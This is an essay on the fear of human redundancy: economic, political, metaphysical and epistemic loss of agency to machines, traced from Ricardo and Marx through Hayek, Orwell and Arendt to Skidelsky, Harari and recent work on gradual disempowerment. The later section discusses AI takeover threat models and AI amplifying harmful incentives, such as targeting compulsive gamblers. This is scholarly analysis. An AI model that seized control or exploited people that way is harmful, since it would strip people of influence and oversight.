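# Human redundancy: the fear that machines and markets will leave people without economic, political, metaphysical or epistemic agency

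## What human redundancy means

Human redundancy is the condition in which an economy, a state or a culture could run as well or better without people's contribution. The term comes from British employment, where workers are made redundant when their employer no longer needs their post. The fear that something similar could happen to people in general dates back roughly to the first factories, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have revived it. People fear losing their wages, but they fear more for their agency, their ability to make choices that shape their own lives and the institutions they live under.

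Because the definition says "could", a person can be redundant and still have a job. A society might keep employing people out of habit, law or kindness long after it had stopped needing their work. But a bricklayer who loses her job in a recession is not redundant in this sense, because employers will need her again when the economy recovers.

Human redundancy can be economic, political, metaphysical or epistemic. Economic redundancy means that production and growth no longer need human work. A translator experiences this on a small scale when her clients have all switched to software and nobody will pay for her work, even though she translates as well as she ever did.

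Political redundancy means that rulers and institutions no longer need people's consent, taxes, labour or military service. For example, if a government draws all its revenue from mines or machines it owns, its citizens can still vote, but the government loses nothing if they go on strike or stop paying tax.

Metaphysical redundancy is the loss of the sense that one's existence or effort has a purpose or a special place. For example, a mathematician works on a proof for three years, and a machine finds it first. Her salary may be safe, but she has lost the reason for those years of work.

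Epistemic redundancy means that people no longer form or check judgements of fact themselves, or that their judgement no longer counts. A doctor who signs off a machine's diagnosis because she has no way to check it is no longer judging for herself. British postmasters' judgement did not count in the Horizon scandal, when courts wrongly convicted them based on evidence from a faulty computer system. In *Can We Avoid a Franken-Future with AI?*, an interview with the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the British economic historian Robert Skidelsky cites their case as an example of what happens when nobody can hold a system to account.

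### Jobs, skills and influence

Losing a job, losing the value of all one's skills, and losing influence over institutions are different misfortunes, though people who worry about machines often treat them as one. Losing a job need not cause the other two.

A person who loses a job loses all economic value only if no other work remains at which she is worth her pay. The handloom weavers of early industrial Britain are the standard example of lost jobs. Their wages fell from 23 shillings a week in 1800 to 6 shillings in 1830, as Skidelsky recounts in *Will the population become redundant?*, and 240,000 handloom jobs disappeared between 1829 and 1860. But the power loom could only weave, and other employers still needed people's hands, eyes and judgement. Between 1800 and 1915 the population of Europe outside the Russian empire grew from 152 million to 315 million, real incomes rose greatly,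 and the working week fell from a peak of 60 to 70 hours to about 55. However, about 40 million people left Europe between 1890 and 1915, and Skidelsky thinks that without this outlet the continent might well have had some redundant population.

Being economically needed is neither necessary nor sufficient for political influence. In ancient Greece, slaves did the work that let citizens take part in politics, which was considered the good life. The economy depended on the slaves, but they had no say in government, while the citizens who governed looked down on working for a living. A pensioner today may have no job and no marketable skills, yet her vote counts as much as a surgeon's. It is much harder to say whether her vote would still carry weight in a state that needed nobody's work.

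### The idea before AI

*The Poorest Things Superfluous* (Connor, 2011) traces the word "redundancy" back to a sense of overflow, often a welcome one. A writer in 1769, for example, admired the "redundant fertility" of Guiana's soil. Today "redundant" most often describes an employee whom nobody needs. Engineers use it in a third sense, for parts they deliberately add to a structure as a safeguard against failure. A redundant thing can therefore be either a spare or waste, and the economists and sociologists who wrote about redundant people did not all mean the same one.

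David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, had believed that machines benefited every class. He thought that if a stocking-maker dismissed some of his workers, the capital that had paid their wages would be used to employ them making something else. In 1821 he used a worked example to retract this view, in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

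Ricardo concluded that a machine may "render the population redundant" without making its owner poorer, and that workers were right to believe machinery often hurt them. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wage fund and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine while the rest keep producing goods. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is no poorer than before. But once he has spent his usual £2,000, only £5,500 remains for next year's wages. From then on, the machine and the smaller workforce have to produce only £7,500 of goods a year to give him the same profit. Total output has halved and the wage bill has fallen by more than half, but the capitalist has no reason to object.

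The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. If the capitalist's business in Ricardo's example were the whole economy, the labour share would fall from 87 per cent (£13,000 out of £15,000) to 73 per cent (£5,500 out of £7,500). Complete economic redundancy would reduce it to roughly zero. Skidelsky remarks in passing that labour's share stayed constant throughout the industrial age. If he is right, Ricardo's example never became the general case.

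Ricardo called workers "redundant" when they were too numerous for the funds available to employ them. He thought these funds would usually recover, because inventions arrive gradually, cheaper goods make saving easier, and new savings pay for new workers. He also opposed discouraging machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. He assumed throughout, with little defence, that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

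Ricardo's example of farm horses is less famous than his example of the machine, but more disturbing. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would get a larger crop if he fed the food of fifty of them to horses, so he makes the switch. Total output can rise and the men may still lose, because the food that used to be their wages now goes to the horses.

Karl Marx attributed the surplus of workers to the growth of capital itself rather than to particular inventions. Marx's *Capital* describes how, as capital grows, the fraction spent on wages falls from a half to a third, a quarter and eventually an eighth. Employment can still rise, but more slowly than the number of people who need it, and the result is a "relatively redundant population", larger than capital requires on average. Capital still needs these people, because a new industry such as the railways must find large numbers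 of workers at once without taking them from other trades. Marx quotes the Oxford economist Herman Merivale, who argued that a country that shipped its unemployed abroad during a slump would be short of workers at the first recovery and would need a generation to replace them. Marx's "industrial reserve army" is therefore redundant in the sense that a spare part is, idle but necessary.

Economists still use John Maynard Keynes's phrase "technological unemployment". In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he used it to describe what happens when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this unemployment would be temporary, but he worried more about the age of leisure that would follow. Evolution had shaped human beings to struggle for subsistence, he argued, and if they won the struggle, "mankind will be deprived of its traditional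 purpose". This loss of purpose is metaphysical redundancy, and in Keynes's essay it occurs once everyone is comfortably off.

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's *Wasted Lives* (2003) describes redundant people as waste rather than spare parts. The book is about migrants, refugees and other outcasts, a "redundant population" that modernization inevitably produces, according to the publisher's summary. Modernizing countries used to send their surplus people to places that had not yet modernized, but no such places are left. A 2025 New Statesman essay on Bauman contrasts his view with Marx's. In the industrial age, it argues, even a failed producer had a role, which was to wait for the next boom or war, but Bauman's "flawed consumer", who cannot afford to shop in a society of shoppers, has no such role.

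All of these writers had in mind some part of the population, however large. The present fear extends the thought to everybody.

### Skidelsky's three stories

Skidelsky's *The Machine Age* (November 2023) is the fullest recent history of the fear of human redundancy. It starts by distinguishing tools from machines. A tool extends the muscles of the person who holds it, but "a row of tools can't make a car", as Skidelsky writes in *Machines made the modern world*, an article introducing the book. Machines can make things on their own, so they multiply what people can produce but can also make people unnecessary.

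Skidelsky tells three stories, each with a promise and an opposing threat. In the story about work, machines could free people from toil or make them useless. He thinks economists have misjudged the threat because they treat work only as a cost, when it is also a condition of a meaningful life, and because nothing automatically spreads the gains to everyone. He later said in *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?* (2024) that workers facing a machine stood to lose both their livelihood and the meaning of their lives.

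The story about freedom sets the Enlightenment's promise of release from religious dogma against its opposite, algorithmic dictatorship. Its emblem is the Panopticon, a prison Jeremy Bentham designed in 1786 so that the governor could see into every cell without being seen, and the prisoners would police themselves. Bentham wanted to run schools, hospitals and workplaces the same way. Skidelsky argues that digital tracking now works like the Panopticon, except that people enter voluntarily and find it hard to leave. In the story about survival, science is supposed to protect people from natural disaster but brings the means of human extinction through nuclear war, global warming or engineered pandemics.

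Skidelsky traces all three to a single cause, the "mechanical philosophy", a term he takes from an 1829 essay by Thomas Carlyle. It is the view of the world, and then of people, as mechanisms that one can study and improve. Engineers applied it to work and reformers applied it to society, which is why he calls economic redundancy "just one aspect of the broader problem of human redundancy". He argues that culture comes from human imperfection, so a project to perfect people would end by removing what is human in them. He calls this outcome spiritual extinction and models it on Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens enjoy their loss of freedom. He sees two remedies: technical fixes for each new danger, or less dependence on machines. He thinks only the second makes human sense, and that it would require a recovery of religious thought on a scale he finds inconceivable.

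His scheme partly overlaps with the four kinds of redundancy. Uselessness covers the economic and metaphysical kinds. Algorithmic dictatorship covers the political kind and, where platforms steer what people read, some of the epistemic kind. Extinction is not a form of redundancy, since a nuclear war could kill people whom every economy still needed. The third story is the least settled of the three. In his *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (2024), its promise has become better health and longer life.

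In *Human Says No*, a review of Skidelsky's *The Machine Age*, the historian David Edgerton credits Skidelsky with a needed attack on technological hype but complains that this is "not a book about machines, but about books," most of which are not about machines either. The complaint is fair, and it limits what *The Machine Age* can prove. Its survey of authors from Plato to Orwell shows that the fear is old and that clever people have shared it. Judging whether the fear was ever justified requires evidence on wages, hours and employment, and Skidelsky's essay on redundant populations is the better source for that.

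His line between tools and machines is open to question too. The machines of 1821 did not make things on their own, as Ricardo saw. People had to build them, feed them and mend them, and this went on being true of every machine that followed. Skidelsky's description fits a machine that nobody has had to reckon with until recently. The usual name for it is artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI able to do all economically valuable work. In *Humans and Machines*, a text based on talks he gave in 2025, Skidelsky explains what would change. When machines took over a task in the past, people moved on to tasks that machines could not yet do. AGI could take the new jobs as well as the old ones, which closes the route by which the weavers' grandchildren escaped. (He can be oddly dismissive of the machine itself. The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023) takes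 issue with his claim that science rules out a superintelligent computer able to annihilate humanity, and a machine that could do everybody's job would seem to be a good part of the way there.)

AGI would cost money to run because it would need compute, the computing resources on which AI systems run. Employers could buy compute instead of paying wages, roughly as the farmer in Ricardo's example could buy fodder, and the owners of that compute would own what had replaced the workers.

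There are four competing views of what would follow. Some people expect gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture in small steps, without a sudden takeover by AI. Others think the danger lies with the people who own the machines or command the state, because they would no longer have to bargain with anyone else. Some economists and historians argue that people will still be needed, as they were after the power loom. Others accept that people will no longer be needed and welcome the life without necessary work that Keynes looked forward to. The four groups disagree about what happens to pay and jobs when machines can do the work, whether people keep political power when the state does not need them, whether they can still judge facts for themselves, and whether a meaningful life depends on being needed.

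## How this fear differs from the fear of state power

The fear of human redundancy resembles the older and better-known fear of a state with unlimited power over its citizens. The two are easy to confuse because both end with people who have no say in how they live. But the owners of sufficiently capable machines might want nothing from other people, whereas a tyrant wants a great deal from his subjects.

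### The ruler who wants something

The most famous portrayal of the all-powerful state is George Orwell's novel *1984* (1949), in which the ruling Party of Oceania watches its members through screens in their homes. The hero, Winston Smith, works in the Records Department, rewriting old newspapers to agree with whatever the Party now claims. When Oceania's wartime enemy changes from Eurasia to Eastasia in the middle of a public rally, five years of political writing become false. The whole department works eighteen hours a day to correct it, sleeping on mattresses in the corridors.

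Much of this work takes care, imagination and a good knowledge of geography. Winston hates the Party but still wants his forgeries to be perfect. The Party needs competent clerks like him to control the past. It also wants belief as well as obedience, so after the Party arrests Winston, his torturer keeps going until Winston loves Big Brother, the Party's leader.

People can refuse a ruler who wants their labour, taxes, military service or belief. In the Oceania of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, refusal is almost hopeless, but the Party would hardly spend so much effort on spying if refusal couldn't harm it.

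The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek feared the state as an employer. In the condensed edition of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1945) argued that socialist planning would end in dictatorship even if the planners were sincere democrats. Voters can agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on its contents, so parliament has to hand the decisions to experts, and eventually to somebody with the power to impose them. Whoever directs the economy then directs most of life, because almost everything people do depends on other people's work. The full text quotes Leon Trotsky, by then an exile from the Soviet state he had helped to found, on what this does to dissent. He wrote that where the state is the only employer, the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat becomes "who does not obey shall not eat".

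The liberal remedies for this danger all restrain somebody. Rights limit what a government may do to people, elections let voters dismiss it, and the division of powers lets courts and parliaments check ministers. Hayek put great weight on the rule of law, which binds a government to rules announced in advance, so that people can plan their lives around them. He compared it to putting up signposts instead of ordering people to take a particular road. He did not think elections were enough, since an elected government with unlimited powers can still treat people as it likes.

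### Exploitation and irrelevance

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari contrasts the fear of irrelevance with the older fear of exploitation. An ordinary man in the Soviet Union, Germany or the United States in 1938 might have had a grim life, but propaganda posters showed him miners and steelworkers as the heroes of the future. An ordinary man in 2018 heard about machine learning and blockchain and suspected that none of it was about him. Harari points out that people who were vital to the economy but lacked political power made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions. He thinks people are in a weaker position when they still have political power but are losing their economic worth, and that by 2050 they might form a "useless class".

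Harari does not spell out why irrelevance is harder to fight, but the arithmetic of a strike makes the reason fairly clear. Suppose 500 dockers unload ships for a port company, which takes in £200,000 a day and pays them £75,000. If they strike, the company loses £200,000 in revenue but saves only £75,000 in wages, so it is £125,000 a day worse off and has good reason to make an offer. Now suppose the company has bought cranes that can do the same work without the dockers for £50,000 a day. If the dockers strike now, the company switches on the cranes and is £25,000 a day better off than before. The most the dockers can hold out for is the £50,000 that the cranes would cost, or £100 a day each instead of £150. As the cranes get cheaper, that maximum falls, however united the dockers are.

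The same reasoning applies to soldiers who refuse to fight for an army that has other means of fighting. A government that needs fewer soldiers has to worry about fewer people refusing. Harari gives the example of the West Bank, where he says surprisingly few Israeli soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians with the help of cameras, drones and software that sifts phone calls and Facebook posts.

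People who cannot strike can still vote, riot or appeal to other people's consciences. Harari suggests that they are already using their votes while voting still works, and he interprets Brexit and the election of Donald Trump as the work of voters who feared they were losing their economic worth. The evidence for this is thin. Harari concedes that most people were only dimly aware of AI, and that Trump told voters that Mexicans would take their jobs and never mentioned algorithms. The contrast between exploitation and irrelevance can be sound even if it influenced nobody's vote in 2016.

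Harari does not always separate the fear of irrelevance from the fear of exploitation, though. Towards the end of the article he compares people to dairy cows, tame creatures bred to produce enormous amounts of data for companies such as Google and Facebook, and he predicts that data will become the most important asset of the century. This is a fear of exploitation, since dairy cows are useful to their owners. If companies depend on people's data, people could withhold it, and Harari's worry becomes that they will rely on the network too heavily to dare. The fear becomes one of irrelevance only if machines stop needing data from people or already have enough of it.

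### The two fears compared

| | Fear of state power | Fear of redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A ruler, party or planning board that sets out to control people | Often nobody in particular: many employers and officials each choose the cheaper or better machine |
| What they want from people | Work, taxes, soldiers, obedience, belief | Little or nothing |
| What leverage people have | They can strike, desert, withhold taxes or stop believing | They can vote, protest or appeal to conscience, for as long as somebody has to listen |
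| What the harm is | Coercion, punishment, forced belief | Neglect, dependence, loss of influence and purpose |
| Which remedy fits | Rights against the state, elections, divided powers, many employers | An income and a say that do not depend on being useful |

The liberal remedies work poorly against redundancy because they forbid certain acts, and redundancy can come about without anyone committing those acts. Nobody has arrested or censored the translator whose clients switched to software, or taken her property. Her right to work means that no one may stop her from working, not that anyone has to hire her. Elections are the one remedy that protects people against both state power and redundancy, provided that the winners still have the power to change what happens and some reason to keep their promises.

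The remedies can also conflict. If people are to have an income that does not depend on their work, somebody has to pay it, most obviously the state. In *The Road to Serfdom*, even Hayek supported a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing for everybody, and saw no threat to general freedom in it. But he called it an "important question" whether people who relied on the community in this way should keep all the same liberties as the rest indefinitely. He was writing about a small minority and did not pursue the question. In an economy that needed nobody's work, it would apply to almost everyone. A state that paid almost everyone's income would look rather like the sole employer that Trotsky described, except that it would not need anybody to work.

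### What markets protect

Hayek thought that private property was the most important guarantee of freedom, and that it protected people who owned nothing almost as well as those who did. When many owners control the means of production, none of them has complete power over anyone, and a worker who falls out with one employer can go to another. He wrote that a millionaire who employs you has far less power over you than the lowest official who can decide whether you may work at all. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he claimed that a member of a small religious or racial minority who owns no property is freer, as long as others in his community have some and can employ him, than he would be with a nominal share in property that everyone owned in common.

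The argument depends mostly on the words "can employ him". Competition protects a worker because employers bid against each other for her work. If every employer would rather have a machine, the number of employers makes no difference. The market then protects only people who have something else to sell or own, such as land, shares or compute.

Hayek argued that in a competitive society it is no insult to a person when a particular firm tells him it does not need him, because the judgement is about one job. Under central planning, officials would have to decide "whether he is of use for anything", which Hayek thought much worse. He came close to the fear of redundancy when he admitted that prolonged mass unemployment could have a very similar effect on many people. He could treat this as an aside because he regarded mass unemployment as a fault in the economy that monetary policy or public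 works might cure. People who fear redundancy think that mass unemployment could become permanent, and that the market could leave people of no use for anything without any official deciding so.

A defender of Hayek could reply that impersonal misfortune is easier to bear. Hayek thought people put up with suffering that could hit anyone but resent suffering that an authority has chosen for them. He was probably right about the resentment, but it can be useful when people can act on it. People who blame a planning board know whom to petition or overthrow. When every port has bought cranes, a docker has nobody to blame who could reverse the change alone.

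Another defence is Hayek's argument, recounted in Skidelsky's *The AI Road to Serfdom?*, that prices ought to fall as technology advances. Machines make goods cheaper, so real wages rise without trade unions or minimum wages. Skidelsky adds the condition that competition for the remaining jobs must not push money wages down. If prices halve, a weekly wage of £500 buys twice as much as before. Cheaper goods would also help anyone who had savings, a pension or a state income, and over time they would make such incomes cheaper to provide. But they would not provide an income to people who have lost their wages.

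Skidelsky has a pessimist warn that "a new serfdom beckons" unless people act together to control innovation. "Serfdom" is slightly the wrong word for redundancy, because a medieval lord depended on his serfs' labour. But Skidelsky does describe something like serfdom, a future in which a tiny class of rich owners enjoys the services of a badly paid majority. The majority would lose most of their bargaining power but keep some, because they would still have work and could in principle withhold it.

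Hayek also argued that no central board can keep track of constantly changing supply and demand, whereas in a market prices record the relevant facts and each business can watch a few of them as an engineer watches dials. Harari gives much the same explanation for the failure of the Soviet economy, but thinks that AI could reverse the advantage, because machine learning improves with more data and a central authority can collect the most. This weakens Hayek's argument less than it seems to, because he expected markets to become more necessary as economies became more complex, and firms that all use AI would make the economy more complex too. A planner would gain only if the capacity to process information grew faster than the amount of information to process. Even then, Hayek's point about freedom would still apply, because an efficient central planner would have complete power over people,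 possibly without the loss of output that central planning used to cause.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Oceania does not quite fit the simple contrast in which tyrants need people and machines do not. In Orwell's novel, Winston reads a forbidden book according to which the three superpowers fight over a region around the equator that holds about a fifth of the world's population. Any economic motive they have is to capture labour, and whoever holds the region uses up its people "like so much coal or oil". Yet their labour is "not really necessary to the world's economy", because everything they make goes into the war, and world society would work in much the same way without them. The war needs few soldiers, most of them specialists. Its main purpose is to use up what machines produce, so that ordinary people do not get richer.

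Orwell had therefore already imagined a state whose machines could supply everyone and whose rulers destroyed the surplus. The Party watches its members closely, but the proles, the working class who make up about 85 per cent of Oceania, get beer and football and are mostly left alone. The novel already has machines that write fiction, and machines could also take over Winston's work as a forger. But the Party's leaders would still need him as a victim, because they want power over other people above all.

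The German-born political theorist Hannah Arendt took this much further in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She argued that traditional tyranny rested on mutual fear between ruler and people, whereas Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union aimed at "a system in which men are superfluous". She had already made this claim in a magazine essay, *The Concentration Camps* (1948), observing that such regimes took pride in needing no "human help of any kind". They distrusted even their own believers, because a person who has freely decided to support a regime can change his mind. The Soviet state, for example, treated foreign communists who fled to Moscow as a menace.

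Arendt thought that totalitarian regimes came near their goal of making people superfluous only in the concentration camps. Guards there punished people who had committed no crime, and prisoners did work that produced nothing and profited no one. If she is right, the fear of state power already included a fear of redundancy in its worst form.

The totalitarian regimes Arendt described and a fully automated economy would make people superfluous in nearly opposite ways. Arendt wrote that people were superfluous to totalitarian rulers insofar as they were more than reflexes and functions. The rulers still needed people to drive the trains and guard the fences, but they wanted to eliminate the individual who might do something unexpected. A fully automated economy would eliminate the need for people's work, though they could keep their individual freedom. A redundant engineer in a rich democracy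 might still have the freedom of speech that an employed engineer in Stalin's Russia lacked.

Making people superfluous by force also took enormous effort. Arendt listed purges, mass killings and arbitrary arrests, and thought that the regimes never completely succeeded. A later review essay, *Hannah Arendt and the idea of total domination*, finds her unclear about whether the Nazis achieved total domination even in the camps, and notes that moral life survived among the prisoners. People could become economically redundant through a long series of ordinary purchases, without any such campaign.

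Arendt also thought that one condition could lead to the other. Unemployment, homelessness and a growing population had made masses of people feel superfluous before any dictator acted on the idea. She found earlier examples of superfluous people in Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, set in the age of empire. The Hannah Arendt Papers' *The Role of Experience in Hannah Arendt's Political Thought* recounts that she read the novel as the meeting of Africans with "superfluous" Europeans, adventurers who went looking for ivory and had few scruples about slaughtering whoever lived there. She warned that the death camps would remain a temptation after the regimes that built them had fallen, because they had shown the quickest way to get rid of people an economy had no use for. This is the strongest reason not to treat the two fears as alternatives, since a government loses nothing by harming people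 it does not need, and they have little to bargain with.

### How new the fear is

Writers imagined a society of unnecessary people well before Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate cells, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. They have almost nothing to do except exchange ideas, and a popular lecturer warns them against first-hand ideas. When the Machine begins to fail, no one understands it well enough to repair it. Forster's world has some coercion, since the authorities can expel a troublemaker to the surface to die, but most people are content. Their trouble is that they have let themselves become useless, both as workers and as judges of what is true.

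Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) is closer to the fear of redundancy. Vonnegut, who had worked for General Electric, describes an America in which machines do nearly all the work and a small class of engineers and managers runs the machines. Everyone whose test scores are too low for that class must choose between the army and a labour corps that fills potholes. The state houses and insures these people, and their homes are full of appliances, but they are miserable because nobody needs them. They revolt and smash the machines, but by the end some of the rebels are happily mending a broken drinks machine.

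Both stories belong to a wider tradition, which Cole (2017), in *Dystopia and Political Imagination in the Twentieth Century*, traces to the late nineteenth century, when people began to doubt that technical progress would also improve them. He separates the post-war fear of totalitarian states from fears about mass society and about rule by technical experts, both of which could come true in countries that still held free elections. The fear of redundancy comes from this second group. But most of the writers Cole discusses were afraid that people would become tightly controlled parts of one vast organisation, which would still need them, whereas the members of Vonnegut's labour corps complain that they are not needed.

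The fear is at least a century old, or two centuries old if one counts Ricardo's redundant workers, but Harari's political argument from it is more recent. Ricardo worried about workers' wages and Forster about what idleness would do to people's minds and bodies. Neither asked whether ordinary people had won their say in government partly because somebody needed their work. Harari's argument also depends on machines that earlier writers did not quite imagine. Vonnegut's America still needs a few thousand people like Paul Proteus, the senior manager with a famous name whom the rebels choose as their figurehead, and any of them could walk out. One of Proteus's colleagues loses his job after designing a device that does it, and with AGI the rest would lose theirs in the same way.

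## The case that people lose control by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI without the takeover found in most such stories, in which a machine outwits its makers and seizes power, usually fast. A revised version, *Position*, was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In the paper's account, companies, governments and audiences each replace people with AI for ordinary reasons. It explains how a whole society might lose its leverage, as Harari feared, without anyone choosing that outcome, and why the society might be unable to regain it.

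The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and also by doing the work that these systems depend on.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
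4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because money buys political influence and political influence makes money.
6. If all of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and possibly unable to keep themselves alive.

AI could make an existing bad incentive worse. For example, if a gambling app earns most of its money from compulsive gamblers, its owner already profits by keeping them playing. The owner would profit more if an AI worked out when each gambler was least able to resist and sent an offer at that moment.

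### Explicit and implicit control

Explicit control is the influence people have through deliberate acts. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses the example of buying coffee, which gives cafés, importers and growers a reason to supply more. If enough people switched to tea, some growers would eventually dig up their coffee bushes, though no customer had asked them to.

Implicit control is the influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. A café owner may not care about his barista, but he has to pay her enough to live nearby, and she will refuse if he tells her to put something poisonous in the milk. Even employers who care about nobody have to keep most people fed, housed, trained and more or less willing to work. Governments likewise depend on clerks and soldiers, who may leak information, stall or refuse orders. Implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has yet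 existed without it.

Explicit control also depends on implicit control more than it seems to. The barista buys her coffee with her wages. If a machine replaces her, the café will still respond to its customers, but she will no longer be one of them unless she has another income. Voting is different because it doesn't require a job.

### Why employers would replace people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes four pressures on the economy, the most familiar of which is competition. A firm that keeps its staff when AI can do the work more cheaply will lose customers to a rival that uses AI instead.

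AI is also easy to copy. A hospital that needs another surgeon has to wait more than ten years for somebody to train, or hire one from another hospital. Once a program can do a job, its owner can run a thousand copies as soon as they have enough compute. An employer who wants to expand quickly might therefore choose AI even if people were slightly cheaper.

Governments regulate AI more lightly than they regulate labour. Employers have to follow rules on hours, safety, minimum pay and dismissal, and they usually also pay tax on wages. Suppose payroll taxes add 15 per cent to the cost of a clerk who earns £30,000, bringing it to £34,500. A program that costs £33,000 a year to run is then cheaper for the employer, although without the tax the clerk would be cheaper. Governments could remove this pressure by changing the tax, but they could do less about how easy software is to copy.

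The fourth pressure is falling investment in human skill, which can begin before machines can do the work well. A law student who expects software to do legal research by the time she graduates has little reason to learn it, and a law firm that expects the same has little reason to teach her. A few years later the firm buys the software, partly because this expectation has made good human researchers scarce.

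### How the loss spreads

When people lose influence in the economy, they also lose some influence over the state. If most of a country's tax revenue comes from wages, ministers have to worry about whether people are working and content. As AI takes over jobs, more of the revenue comes from the companies that run it, and ministers have to worry about those companies instead. The companies can then press for lighter rules on AI, which speeds up the replacement of workers and makes the government even more dependent on the companies' taxes.

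*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process within government. It argues that institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it. People keep their votes and their formal authority while the real decisions are made elsewhere. A benefits office, for example, might let a program decide every claim in a second and keep one official to hear appeals. Claimants could still appeal, but the official would have to trust the program's decisions to get through the queue. Whether offices would go this far depends on how much a wrong decision hurts them, since courts and newspapers can punish mistakes.

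Culture affects both the economy and the state, because it shapes what people want to buy and whom they vote for. If AI produced most of the songs, news and conversation that people enjoy, it could gradually make handing over decisions seem natural. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson criticises the argument but accepts that AI could remove one constraint on culture. Until now, a culture had to keep its members productive, and therefore alive. A group that came to believe farming was wicked would have starved, and its beliefs would have died out. If machines did the farming, the belief could spread without anyone starving.

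The same links could also keep people in control. Voters who still had power could tax the AI companies and share out the money, and people with money could pay for the culture they wanted. A downward spiral would require something that weakens all three systems at once. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the falling need for human work and thought would do this, because it would reach business, government and culture at roughly the same time.

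### Losing a share and losing a living

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, even though they may be getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, they lose what they already had, including, in the worst case, food and shelter.

Suppose people control 80 of an economy worth 100. The economy grows to 1,000, and people now control 200 of it. Their share has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent, but they can buy two and a half times as much as before, and few of them will protest. Now suppose that whoever controls the other 800 wants land and electricity for data centres and bids up the price of everything people need tenfold. People's 200 now buys only what 20 bought before, a quarter of what they started with. In Ricardo's example, farmhands lost their food to horses in much the same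 way.

In the example, people would have the most reason to resist once they were worse off in absolute terms, but by then they would control only a fifth of the economy.

### A market outcome that nobody wants

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market in which firms replace workers until the firms' own owners lose money. This happens because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps everything it saves on her wages, but every firm in the market shares the loss when she spends less.

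Suppose ten firms share a market equally, and each could automate some of its work. Automating saves a firm 100, but its dismissed workers then spend 150 less, which costs each of the ten firms 15. A firm that automates alone saves 100 and loses 15, so it is 85 better off. If all ten automate, each saves 100 but loses 150, so each is 50 worse off than if none had automated.

| Change in one firm's profit | Its nine rivals keep their workers | Its nine rivals automate |
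|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its workers | 0 | −135 |
| The firm automates | +85 | −50 |

The firm is 85 better off if it automates, whatever its rivals do, so its managers have no reason to hold back even if they foresee the whole disaster.

The example simplifies the model by assuming that automation has no set-up costs. Let *s* be the saving, *ℓ* the spending lost when one firm automates, and *N* the number of firms. If *m* firms automate, the profit of each changes by *s* − *mℓ*/*N*, while each of the others loses *mℓ*/*N*. Automating pays a firm whenever *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, here 100 against 15. If they all automate, they all end up worse off when *s* is less than *ℓ*, here 100 against 150. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 150 and so would keep its workers, which means that competition makes the trap worse.

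The trap catches owners only if AI is cheaper than people but not far cheaper. Suppose the workers in the example earned 200 and AI does their work for 100. If the cost of AI fell to 20, each firm would save 180, and each would still be 30 better off if all ten automated. The owners would then have no reason to want restraint, and only the workers would lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about AI that keeps improving, so the outcome nobody wants may lead to one that owners want and workers cannot prevent.

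In the fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, and firms can automate too much even when AI is cheap. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half their income in the firms' market, and dismissed workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. If very many firms compete, each automates twice as much as would be best for the firms as a group. By the model's formula, their profits are then exactly what they would have been without AI.

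A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not remove the trap in this model. It would give people more to spend, but a firm would still gain 85 by automating. A tax on profits would not remove it either, because the firm would still keep part of that gain. A tax on each automated task equal to the harm done to other firms, which is 135 in the example, would remove it. A firm that automated alone would then save 100 but pay 135 in tax and lose 15 in sales, leaving it 50 worse off.

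The model is much simplified, with one market, one period and, in its basic form, owners who spend nothing on what their firms sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that spending by owners would reduce the problem but could not remove it in cases like the example. The result also depends on how much of their income dismissed workers recover. If they moved to better-paid jobs, each firm's automation would bring customers to its rivals, and firms would automate too little.

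### Whether people would notice and stop it

A slow loss of control gives people time to react. Davidson argues that a violent takeover by AI might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, but people could study gradual disempowerment as it happened and would have AI to help them respond. He also thinks few people would have to agree. A handful of countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and rivals who deal with each other year after year can learn to cooperate. At worst, he suggests, leaders could sit out the competition in a bunker and take charge of the winnings afterwards.

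The ten firms show why an agreement might be hard to keep. Suppose seven of them promise not to automate and the other three go ahead. The seven lose 45 each, slightly less than the 50 they would each lose if every firm automated, while the other three gain 55 each. Any of the seven that broke its promise would gain 40 instead of losing 45, so the firms are unlikely to keep a voluntary promise. A government that could fine firms for breaking it would solve the problem, as long as the government itself had not come to depend on the firms.

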